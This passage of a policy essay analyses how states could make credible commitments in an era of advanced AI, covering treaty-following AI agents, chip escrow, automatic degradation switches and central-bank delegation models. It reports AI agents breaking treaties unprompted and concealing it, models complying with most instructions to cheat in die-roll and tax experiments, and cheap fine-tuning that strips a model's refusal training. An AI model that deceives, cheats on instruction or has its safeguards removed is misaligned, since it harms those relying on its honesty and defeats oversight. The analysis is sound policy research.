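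A could reduce this problem by updating the system less often, but it would then rely on an ageing model while its rivals improved theirs. A could also require each new model to follow the same treaty, but B would still need evidence that the new model followed it as well as the old one had.

### Agents that break treaties unprompted

AI agents could also make states' promises less credible. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article that argues for binding AI agents to treaties, describes the danger of agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. Such agents might violate a treaty without orders because they calculate that it would benefit their state. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, and might assume the worst. Even a government that meant to keep its word would then struggle to convince others that its agents would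 comply.

Human officials break treaties too, sometimes against their government's wishes. But many are unwilling to take part in something they think is wrong, and some would tell the press. They may also fear foreign sanctions, prosecution or the end of their careers if the political mood changes. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, AI agents without legal constraints would lack most of these reasons to refuse, and might be better at hiding what they had done.

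Deniability weakens reputation because other states can't be sure whom to punish. If they blamed A's government for only 40% of the violations it had ordered, the expected loss from breaking the promise would fall from 45 to 18. They could avoid being fooled by punishing every violation, deliberate or not, but this would hurt honest states. Suppose A is honest, but its agents accidentally commit a violation one year in ten, and other states respond by cutting off all future dealings. A will probably lose its reputation eventually whatever it does, so its future dealings are worth only about 21 instead of 45, and it has less reason to stay honest.

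### Experiments on delegated dishonesty

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues offer some evidence that delegation encourages people to cheat. In two of their studies, about 1,400 American participants in all reported the results of ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
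|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| Set a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit | About 15% |

Participants cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it exactly how. The pattern was nearly the same whether they had to use the machine or could choose to. A government could similarly tell its AI agents to gain an advantage over a rival without telling them to break a treaty. If the agents then broke one, the government could truthfully deny having ordered it.

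The researchers also compared how people and AI models responded to written instructions to cheat as much as possible. The human agents followed about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models followed about 60% to 95%, depending on whether the task was reporting die rolls or declaring income for tax. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people in the die-roll task, and only slightly more often in the tax task. Most of the difference in cheating arose because the machines complied more often.

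This evidence applies only indirectly to states. Participants played for a few cents, and no one risked a war or the end of an alliance. The models, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, were several generations old by late 2026. Delegation does not always make people behave worse, either. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

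The attempts to stop the models from cheating are more directly relevant to treaties. General reminders about fairness and integrity often failed. An explicit ban on misreporting the result, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A treaty might supply a ban that specific, but a government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to add it to its own instructions, so the ban would have to be somewhere the government couldn't easily remove it.

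These findings also affect what a treaty-following AI agent should be compared with. If governments are going to use AI agents for military planning and intelligence anyway, the alternative may be an agent with no treaty constraints rather than a human official who might refuse an order or expose it. Binding the agents to treaties would then partly replace a safeguard that human staff now provide without governments having to design it. It would help most with violations that nobody ordered, because a government determined to cheat could still use an unbound agent.

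## Sunk costs and hostages

In the running example, an aggressive State A would gain 100 by breaking its promise to State B and lose 65 in audience costs and reputation. Both penalties also come after the breach, when A may be able to explain away its conduct or ignore its critics. A state that wants to be believed can instead put up something valuable in advance. It can spend money it will never recover (a sunk cost) or hand over a hostage that it will lose if it breaks its word.

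### How a sunk cost reveals resolve

Suppose a country is thinking of attacking a small neighbour but will hold back if it believes that the neighbour's protector would fight. A committed protector values the neighbour's safety at 50, and a lukewarm one values it at 10. Either could build a base there for 20. If the base deterred the attack, the committed protector would gain 30 on balance and the lukewarm one would lose 10. Only the committed protector would build it, so the attacker can infer commitment from the base even if it has no military use. If the base cost only 5, both would build it, and the attacker could not infer from it which kind of protector it faced.

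*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares sunk costs with tied hands in a formal model. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A leader whose hands are tied loses nothing if the threat works, whereas money spent on a military base is gone either way.

Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model doesn't explain. One possible reason is that real signals mix different types of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible again in a model that includes both effects.

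### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a dispute between two unnamed countries, X and Z. X threatened war unless Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each respondent read about one of the four types of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible version, X had already incurred the cost and would recover it in full if it carried out its threat. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

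| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made threats more credible than a costless threat for every type of cost except instalment costs, where the increase could have been due to chance. A cost of 2 raised credibility only if it was reducible. Quek suggests that respondents thought the prospect of recovering the money gave X a good reason to follow through.

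Comparisons between the four types are less reliable. At a cost of 0 the four threats are the same in substance, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone may have shifted ratings by more than a point. Reducible costs had the lowest rating at that level and therefore the most room to rise. At a cost of 10 they were rated level with tied hands.

These respondents also had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a bargaining game with real incentives. Players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

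Quek finds reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis too. President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantánamo naval base, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. These measures would have reduced American losses in a war, offsetting part of their expense. The hospital report reached Khrushchev shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement, but he learned at about the same time that American forces had gone on high alert, so nobody can say how much the report influenced him.

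One problem with instalment costs is that a state may stop incurring them. Quek observes that such a signal may need a further device to tie the state's hands. For example, a government that backs a promise by pledging to account for its AI chips every year needs others to believe that pledge too.

### Why sunk costs cannot prove restraint

In the base example, the sincere protector had more to gain from being believed, but before a large shift in power, the insincere state does. Patell and Guest use this difference to show that sunk costs can't separate restrained states from aggressive ones.

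Without audience costs or reputation, A could try to show that it is restrained by destroying 30 worth of its own resources. If B believes the signal and waits, a restrained A ends up with −30, which is better than the −40 it would get from a war. An aggressive A loses the same 30, but exploits its lead and ends up with 70. Both kinds of A would destroy the resources, so B learns nothing. The risk of exploitation stays at 50%, and B attacks.

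Raising the price to 120 makes matters worse, because a restrained A would then prefer war to paying. An aggressive A would still pay, since 100 minus 120 leaves it with −20 instead of −40. B should therefore treat such a payment as evidence that A is aggressive.

In general, a restrained A will pay up to what it would lose in the war, and an aggressive A will pay up to that amount plus its gain from breaking the promise. Here the limits are 40 and 140, so the aggressive A will pay any price that the restrained A will. Even if audience costs and reputation reduce the aggressive A's gain to 35, its limit is 75, still above 40.

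The result assumes that war would hurt both kinds of A equally. If it would hurt a restrained A by at least 100 more than an aggressive one, a large enough payment could distinguish them, but B would have to be confident that the difference was that big.

Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whether or not it keeps its promise. This limits the value of some measures that CSET lists as costly signals about AI, such as licensing schemes for algorithms. They may be good policy, but an aggressive state could adopt them too. Patell and Guest add that rivals may learn little from research on making AI models follow their specifications, because developers and governments want that research anyway. But Patell and Guest see one indirect use for a sunk cost, since voters may resent a broken promise more if the country has already spent heavily on it.

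Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives broader reasons why restraint is harder to signal than resolve. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger, so its threats remain informative. Its cooperation is less informative because it may end once the state is no longer weak. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have done so to avoid opposition while it grew.

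Reassuring a rival may also be risky for an honest state. A leader who really will fight can accept enormous audience costs for backing down because he or she never expects to incur them. But a peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable, both to the rival and to third countries. If peaceful states therefore send only weak signals, aggressive states can easily copy those signals.

Yoder's other reason is that the motive for an act is often unclear. A hostile state will claim that its unfriendly acts concern something its rival cares little about. In a dispute over territory, by contrast, each side wants the other to know which issues it cares about most, because it hopes for concessions on them.

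Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. A good assurance would do little harm to a state that kept its word and great harm to one that broke it, even after that state had become much stronger. A hostage could meet both conditions if the state couldn't get it back by cheating.

### Hostages and tripwires

Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over relatives as hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts in 1983. He argued that the best hostage is worth a lot to whoever gives it but little to whoever holds it, because a holder who values it may be tempted to keep it.

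In the running example, adding a hostage worth 35 to audience costs and reputation raises the total penalty to 100, so an aggressive A no longer gains by breaking its promise. A restrained A gets the hostage back and loses nothing. An aggressive A would also hand one over, to avoid the war. B therefore can't tell from the hostage which kind of A it faces, but it can wait in either case.

The best-known hostages of the Cold War were soldiers. In 1966 the strategist Thomas Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would leave the United States no graceful way to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire because it is too small to stop an attack but supposed to bring in a larger army.

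An attacker kills the soldiers in a tripwire force whether or not their government responds, so their deaths, unlike the loss of a deposit, don't by themselves penalise a government that stays out. The government is penalised only if voters or allies would punish it for doing nothing. A tripwire therefore depends on audience costs and reputation, and shares their weaknesses.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that tripwire forces deter attacks. Deaths among the troops don't reliably make the public want a larger war. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after suffering casualties in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. An attacker may also expect to win so quickly that the defender will accept the result, however angry its voters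 are.

Korea is their most persuasive case. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By that September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. The next spring Stalin approved an invasion, provided that it could finish before the United States sent help. The smaller American force was still a tripwire, but it did not deter the invasion.

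American troops did return to fight in Korea, so the threat that Stalin discounted was real. Reiter and Poast infer that he was less concerned with whether the Americans would come than whether they could arrive in time. They acknowledge another explanation, that a speech by the American secretary of state in January 1950 suggested the United States wouldn't defend South Korea. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a deception, and Stalin still worried about American intervention after it.

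Even the West Berlin garrison may not have been the success Schelling thought it was, because archives opened since he wrote indicate that Soviet leaders had no plan to invade.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether troop deaths make the public less willing to back down. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) identifies two reasons why an attack on troops might increase support for escalation: concern for the country's reputation and a desire for revenge. According to Reiter and Poast, Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who abandoned a threat if 20 Americans had already died. Davies and Johns found a similar effect in Britain after the deaths of four pilots. But when Musgrave and Ward asked directly about troops stationed in an attacker's path, the effects were small, limited to certain situations or absent.

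Governments may not want such a binding device to work too well. Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) argues that states usually avoid tying their hands when they make threats, because they want to be able to stay out of a disastrous war. If so, many tripwires leave more room for retreat than Schelling's account implies. A state reluctant to commit itself by stationing soldiers as a tripwire may be just as reluctant to hand over a more effective hostage.

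### AI chips in escrow

Escrow, a deposit held by a third party, doesn't rely on public anger. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An honest state would lose little, because it could still use its chips remotely.

The difficulty is deciding how many chips to send. In the example, a deposit worth 35 is enough only if audience costs and reputation keep their full value. If dominance reduced the value of A's reputation from 45 to 9, the deposit would have to be worth 71.

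The deposit may also lose value. A state made rich by advanced AI might hardly miss chips that seem precious today, and chips become outdated anyway. If a deposit of 35 lost half its value, an aggressive A would again gain about 18 by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

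The deposit, like an imperfect machine, can keep the peace even if it isn't certain to work. B will wait if the deposit would deter slightly under half of the aggressive governments B can imagine, but B still has to guess how much those governments would gain.

Returning the deposit on a fixed date creates another problem, because A can behave well until then and break its promise the next day. Suppose the date falls one year after A gains its lead. With audience costs and reputation still totalling 65, breaking the promise then would gain A 35. At the discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 32 a year in advance, so an aggressive A would wait.

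Chips held abroad avoid this, because A can use them without taking them back. A deposit with a late release date might still be useful if B could strengthen its position in the meantime, by developing its own AI or by negotiating a more lasting settlement.

A might also recover its deposit by force. If the attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, a deposit of 35 deters A only as much as a certain loss of 28 would, and the deposit has to rise to about 44 to deter A as much as a certain loss of 35. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B. A would then have to strike B and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking B alone.

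That reply assumes the host would carry out the penalty, but the host also has a commitment problem. Once A has defeated B, destroying A's chips gains the host nothing and may provoke the most powerful state in the world. If A thinks there is an even chance that the host won't destroy the chips, the deposit has to be worth 70 instead of 35. Williamson's point about hostages applies here too. AI chips are valuable to almost anyone, so the host may be tempted to accuse A of cheating and keep them.

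### Automatic degradation

With automatic degradation, a machine would carry out the penalty even if the host were too frightened to do so. Patell and Guest suggest the machine could disable weapons or financial infrastructure as well as A's data centres. It could act within seconds, before A had time to threaten anyone into withholding the penalty.

The machine also widens the range of possible hostages. A government is unlikely to send its power grid or military computers abroad, but it could in principle fit them with such a device at home. If A needed those assets to exploit its lead, losing them would also reduce what it gained. Suppose shutting down military data centres would cut A's gain from 100 to 70. With audience costs and reputation at 65, the data centres would then have to be worth only another 5 to A to offset that gain.

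However, keeping the hostage at home gives up the main advantage of escrow, which is that the owner doesn't have possession. A controls the buildings, the wiring and the engineers. If A could secretly disconnect the device for 10, data centres worth 35 would add a penalty of only 10. The total penalty would be 75, and an aggressive A would still gain 25 by disconnecting the device and then breaking its promise.

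A could also build new data centres without the device. Patell and Guest note that this would be expensive, which provides some deterrence. They also consider extending the trigger so that an attempt to build unrestricted systems would shut down the existing ones. This would make evasion harder, but the device would then have to detect secret construction as well as an attack.

The parties would have to agree on how long the penalty lasts. Destroying the assets would impose the largest loss. A temporary lock would do less damage after a false trigger, but it would have to cover more assets to deter A equally well.

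A simple switch without AI could respond to an unmistakable event, such as a missile launch. AI would matter more if the promise also covered sabotage, cyberattacks or covert interference, where someone has to judge what happened and who was responsible. An ordinary escrow agent could make that judgement too, but an AI would be faster and harder for A to intimidate. However, the AI's judgement may be worse, and it is easier to tamper with if it sits on A's territory.

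Putting the machine abroad with the chips would combine some of these advantages. A couldn't easily reach the device, and the host wouldn't have to decide whether to use it. A would have to persuade or force the host to disable it before the attack, and the attempt might alert B. The host could still give in, but it would have to do so while B could respond.

These remain proposals, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today. A government would have to greatly fear a preventive war before it gave an automatic switch power over its own military computers.

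### Weapons that put no soldiers at risk

AI may also weaken the older signals by taking soldiers out of danger. Sterbenz and Trager (2019) note in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot. If a tripwire works because soldiers may die, a garrison of drones should be less convincing. Sending cheap machines to a border also shows less willingness to bear the costs of war than sending an army does.

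Amy Zegart argues the opposite in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (published online in 2018 and in print in 2020). As Sterbenz and Trager describe the argument, armed drones make threats believable because a state loses so little by fighting with them. A state doesn't need to prove that it would endure a terrible war if it can carry out its threat without one.

Sterbenz and Trager accept this for conflicts between a strong state and a weak one. A state will fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what it wants, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning something worth 25. Its expected gain is 20, so its threat to fight is a bluff if war would cost 30 but sincere if drones reduce the cost to 5. A weak opponent that can't raise the cost has good reason to believe the threat.

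The strong state loses some other ways to communicate. A diplomatic demand can be informative because it risks provoking the other side, but a state that would easily win a war risks little by making a demand. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which can push both sides into fighting to protect their reputations. They also expect strong states to make threats over smaller issues, because they now have less to lose by fighting over them.

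Between equal rivals, cheap weapons change much less. If each side can devastate the other's cities, war remains extremely destructive even if no soldier is near the front. Suppose that a state would suffer 200 units of harm in such a war, and that using drones would reduce this to 175. Its rival learns almost nothing from the drones' deployment about whether the state would accept the remaining 175. Sterbenz and Trager think that human tripwires will stay useful in these conflicts, and that a willingness to risk lives may become stronger evidence of resolve as risking them becomes less necessary.

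The evidence on tripwires gives some reason to doubt that prediction. If Reiter and Poast are right, Stalin cared more about what American troops could do than about whether their deaths would anger the American public. A large force of autonomous weapons that could delay an invader might then deter better than a few hundred soldiers who could not. It would lose any deterrent effect that comes from risking soldiers' lives, but it would make a quick victory less likely.

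Cheaper fighting mostly weakens assurances. It makes war more attractive to A, which makes A's threats more credible but its promises of restraint harder to believe. If autonomous weapons raised A's gain from exploiting its lead from 100 to 120, the hostage would have to grow from 35 to 55.

B may have such weapons too, and they could lower its cost of a preventive war. If that cost fell from 40 to 25, the risk of exploitation B would tolerate would drop from about 27% to 17%. With a hostage that left a 20% risk, B would have kept the peace before but would now attack.

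## Institutions that tie a government's hands, and the cost of undoing them

Audience costs, reputation and hostages leave State A's leaders free to break their promise to State B if they accept the loss. A government can also hand the decision to somebody who is less tempted to break the promise. Central banks are the best-studied case, and economists have argued since the 1990s over whether delegation makes a promise credible or only replaces one doubtful promise with another. How much A gains from delegating its promise to an AI system depends largely on which side is right.

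### Central banks, legislatures and courts

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why even a well-meaning government may be unable to make a believable promise of low inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. Once wages are set, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so the government is tempted to create it. Firms and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A and B face a similar problem, because A decides whether to keep its word only after B has decided whether to wait.

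Kydland and Prescott favoured fixed rules, while Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that the government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so a promise of low inflation is easier to believe, but the banker will also do less to fight a recession than the public would like. Similarly, A would choose an AI system trained to refuse orders to attack B because the system doesn't share A's temptations.

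Governments also bind themselves by sharing decisions with a legislature. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The Limits of Delegation*, studied "veto players", whose agreement a government needs before it can change a policy. Under some conditions, having several veto players makes promises more credible, because a leader who wants to overrule an independent agency has to persuade the others. This helps B only if at least one veto player would object to exploiting A's lead.

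Leaders can also argue that a restriction doesn't apply. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more say over any first strike. Existing law requires a president who uses force without authorisation to tell Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days. In 2011 the government argued that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" covered by the 60-day limit. A court dismissed a lawsuit by ten members of Congress without deciding whether the government was right.

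A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that the president expected to last more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. A government might also be able to undo such a law just by finding a lawyer willing to reinterpret it.

### Whether treaties constrain the states that sign them

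States usually keep their treaties, but they may sign only those they would have kept anyway. Researchers have debated this at length in the case of one promise to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty agree not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. The IMF doesn't directly reward countries for accepting or punish those that don't, and a country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance.

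Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict current account payments than comparable countries that had not. Simmons attributed their compliance to concern for reputation.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries most likely to comply are also the most likely to sign. In the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came before signing, partly because the IMF urged countries to sign once they had lifted their restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before they signed.

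Comparing the two groups is therefore like testing a drug on patients who chose whether to take it. After adjusting for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as how much a government values liberal economic policies, von Stein concluded that the treaty had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both select governments that are willing to comply and constrain them once they sign. A government that doesn't mean to comply has a reason to stay out because breaking the treaty would hurt it, and one that has signed will try harder to comply when it is tempted not to. They put von Stein's own estimate of the constraint at 13 percentage points and argued that technical choices explained much of the gap between that figure and 27. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories,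 they got a result close to the original.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using a method that relies on fewer assumptions. They found both effects, but the constraint was smaller and lasted longer than Simmons had reported.

Evidence from alliances also depends on how researchers count. An early study found that allies honoured their commitments in 27% of wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked what each treaty required and reported in 2000 that states kept their promises about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of 50% overall and 22% after 1945. These figures probably make alliances look less reliable than they are, because attackers tend to avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight.

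Leeds also found in 2003 that states were more likely to violate an alliance treaty if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. B worries about these same changes in A.

The selection effect does little to help B, because either kind of A would sign a treaty of restraint. B needs the treaty to constrain A after A has gained its lead, and the size of that constraint could decide whether B attacks. If the treaty cut a 50% risk of exploitation by 27 percentage points, B would wait, but if it cut the risk by only 13, B would attack. Both figures come from currency rules, where the gain from cheating is far smaller, so there is no reason to expect either to hold for a treaty of restraint.

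### The relocation objection

A government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low might not be trusted to leave its central bank alone either. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, therefore argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise. The government will want to change the contract just when it would have wanted to create inflation, and for the same reason.

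The objection applies to AI. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents bound to a treaty as a "self-executing" commitment, because they would comply without a new decision by officials. But the commitment holds only if A keeps using those agents and leaves their rules in place. A has therefore replaced a promise not to attack B with a promise not to tamper with the agents, and an aggressive A gains 100 by breaking either one.

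One reply is that the second promise may be harder to break. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argued that a central bank's independence has to be hard to remove only until existing wage contracts expire, because a government that takes longer than that can't surprise anyone. Similarly, a machine would have to hold A back only until B caught up.

The second promise may also be easier to monitor. In some models, delegation helps when the public can see the central bank's terms of appointment but can't monitor policy itself. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, replied that the benefit comes from transparency, not delegation. For A and B, any such advantage would depend on whether B could detect a change to the machine.

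### Jensen's model

Jensen's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* formally models the cost of reversing a delegation, and Rotondi (2000) restates the model in a paper with the same title. The government first announces a penalty that the central banker will incur for inflation. Firms and workers then set wages. Next, the government chooses the penalty it will actually apply, and bears a cost that grows with the square of the difference between the two penalties. The central banker sets inflation last.

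Let *i* be the inflation that the government would produce without delegating, and let *c* be the weight it gives to the cost of changing the penalty. A third number, *s*, is greater than 1 and reflects how strongly surprise inflation raises output and how much the government values that. Inflation is then

*i*/(1 + *cs*²).

The table shows the results if *i* is 4% and *s* is 2.

| Weight on the cost of changing the penalty | Penalty announced | Penalty applied | Inflation |
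|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 4.16 | 3.84 | 0.16% |

Delegation helps only to the extent that reversing it is costly. With a weight of 0.25 on that cost, the government announces a penalty of 6 but applies only a third of it, as everyone expects. Inflation falls as the weight rises but reaches zero only if the weight is infinite. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* reaches the same conclusion in another model of monetary policy.

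The need for an infinite cost depends partly on how the cost varies with the size of the change. In Jensen's model, small changes to the penalty carry almost no cost, so the government always makes some. A's choice in the running example is all or nothing, so a finite undoing cost can deter A. Jensen's model better describes gradual weakening. For example, A might slightly widen its machine's definition of self-defence every year, and no single change would be worth a crisis.

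Jensen also considered a government that has a reputation to protect. Suppose firms and workers expect high inflation for one year after each broken promise. Without delegation, the government will keep inflation at zero if its discount factor is at least 0.5, given the same value of *s*. With delegation it has to be more patient, because the contract still restrains inflation after a broken promise and so makes the year of punishment milder. The required discount factor rises to 0.67 if the weight is 0.25, and to 0.83 if the weight is 1.

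The cost of undoing a machine can't simply be added to A's other penalties, because the machine may reduce those penalties. Suppose A's machines reassured its trading partners enough that half of A's ordinary agreements survived even after A betrayed B. A's reputation would then be worth 22.5 as collateral instead of 45. With audience costs of 20 and an undoing cost of 10, the total penalty would be 52.5, less than the 65 that A would face without a machine.

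Rotondi objects that Jensen left out the central banker's own reputation. A banker who wants people to believe the next inflation target may stick to the one already announced, whatever the government does. The cost of reversal may then have to be high, but it need not be prohibitive. An AI system that A can retrain offers less protection of this kind, because its past conduct doesn't enable it to resist retraining.

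Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, partly accepts McCallum's point. In Perino's model, a government promises to pay a firm if it succeeds at a project, but would rather not pay once the work is done. The government can write the promise into a law that costs as much to repeal as to pass. If repeal costs 10, the firm can trust a promise that costs the government up to 10. The limit is the same if the law appoints an official to decide the payment, so delegation adds nothing when the government knows the right payment in advance.

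If the project's value is uncertain, however, an official who can pay less for a poor project is more useful than a fixed promise. The government then has reason to spend more on making the arrangement hard to repeal. Similarly, A might accept a stronger lock on an AI system that could tell a rescue mission from an invasion than on a crude ban covering both. The system's judgement would make A more willing to accept the lock, but A's commitment would still depend on the lock being hard to undo.

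### Five ways to undo a machine's commitment

The first premise of the case for delegation is that A can't cheaply undo it. A would have at least five ways to try.

| Method | What A does | What could make it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Uses a command that takes precedence over the rule | Another state holds part of the key |
| Switch-off | Shuts the machine down and does without it | A has too few people who can do the work |
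| Retraining | Alters the machine so that it no longer follows the rule | A has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned |
| Successor | Builds a new system without the rule | Chips are scarce, or existing systems refuse to help |
| Rerouting | Gives the task to another system or to people | Every capable system follows the same rule |

A lock on a weapon may constrain a state's soldiers but not its government. Patell and Guest mention permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They stop a rogue officer, but the government that installed them has the codes. An AI system that senior officials could override would have the same limitation.

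If A switches off a machine meant to penalise it, A escapes the penalty. If the machine is meant to refuse forbidden orders, A loses the machine's help by switching it off and must find someone else to carry out those orders.

Retraining may be the cheapest method. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests. In one of the studies they cite, from 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from a large Meta model for less than $200. A military system might be better protected, but A's own engineers would probably have built the protection.

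A could also leave the existing machine unchanged and build a successor without the rule. Since AI systems already help to develop later ones, Patell and Guest consider a system that would refuse to work on any successor that lacked the rule, so that each generation would pass it on to the next. They expect this to be extremely hard, because developers can't yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation. Passing the rule on in this way would also make faulty systems harder to correct, and A's engineers might still build the successor without the machine's help, though more slowly.

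Rerouting is hard to block because many tasks have innocent uses. A treaty-following agent might refuse to plan an attack on B's air defences but agree to help with radar research. A could then pass the results to officers or to an unrestricted system. Patell and Guest warn that preventing this might mean restricting AI's contributions to science in general, which would be very expensive.

A needs only one of these methods to work, so the undoing cost is the lowest of their costs. Suppose an override would cost A 60, switching the machine off 50, a successor 40, rerouting the task 20 and retraining the machine 10. A will choose retraining. Audience costs and reputation add another 65, so breaking the promise costs A 75 in total, and an aggressive A still gains 25 by doing so. If engineers raise the cost of retraining to 45, A will reroute the task instead, and the total rises only to 85.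 To deter A, each of the five methods has to cost at least 35.

### Which of these costs are new

Some of the costs of undoing an institution are just audience or reputation costs. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) distinguishes physical and practical barriers from political costs. Most monetary institutions depend on political costs. A government that can create a central bank by decree can abolish it by decree, but it may fear the reaction of voters, investors and other governments. Creating the institution makes that reaction more likely because it makes a breach easier to see. Dismissing a central banker, for example, is harder to explain away than breaking a promise that a leader can claim reporters misquoted.

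Counting these reactions twice would exaggerate what a machine adds. Suppose A's advisers estimate that overriding the machine would carry a penalty of 35, of which 20 is anger at home. If this is the same anger that already counts as A's audience cost, only 15 is new, so the total penalty is 80 and A breaks its promise.

Physical costs, by contrast, remain even if no one at home or abroad objects. A needs chips and labour to build a replacement, and it loses abilities until it has one. A state that had replaced most of its military planners with treaty-following agents might need years to train new people. This delay is the most distinctive contribution a machine could make, because a finance ministry can take over monetary policy from a central bank much faster than a state can rebuild a lost profession. But the delay protects B only if A can't retrain the agents it already has.

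The time it takes to undo a commitment can also be a physical barrier. Lohmann gives the example of a country that uses the US dollar. Its government could set up a central bank and print its own money, but not within a few weeks or in secret. Prices would adjust before it finished, so it could no longer surprise anyone.

Suppose A would need so long to replace its machine that B would have a 40% chance of catching up in the meantime. A's expected gain falls from 100 to 60. If A incurs the penalties of 65 as soon as it starts work, it will keep the machine. If A can work in secret, it can wait to see whether it still has its lead and break the promise only if it does. It would have a 60% chance of a net gain of 35, worth 21 on average, so it would build the replacement if the work cost less than 21.

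The relocation objection is weakest where the government can't take the power back by itself. No euro-area government can dismiss the European Central Bank, and changing the bank's basic mandate requires a treaty amendment that every EU member must ratify. State A could similarly let another state hold the weights of its AI system or part of the key needed to alter them. To regain control, A would have to persuade or coerce that state, or build a new system.

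### The landmine treaty

In 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and they met little resistance. Russia never joined the convention. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later.

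Neither domestic audiences nor legislatures prevented withdrawal. Finland's parliament voted to leave the treaty by 157 to 18. Humanitarian organisations objected, but these governments were more worried about Russia. They also broke no promise by leaving, since the treaty allows it. Leeds's finding about changed circumstances fits this case, although here the threat to the signatories had changed more than their own power.

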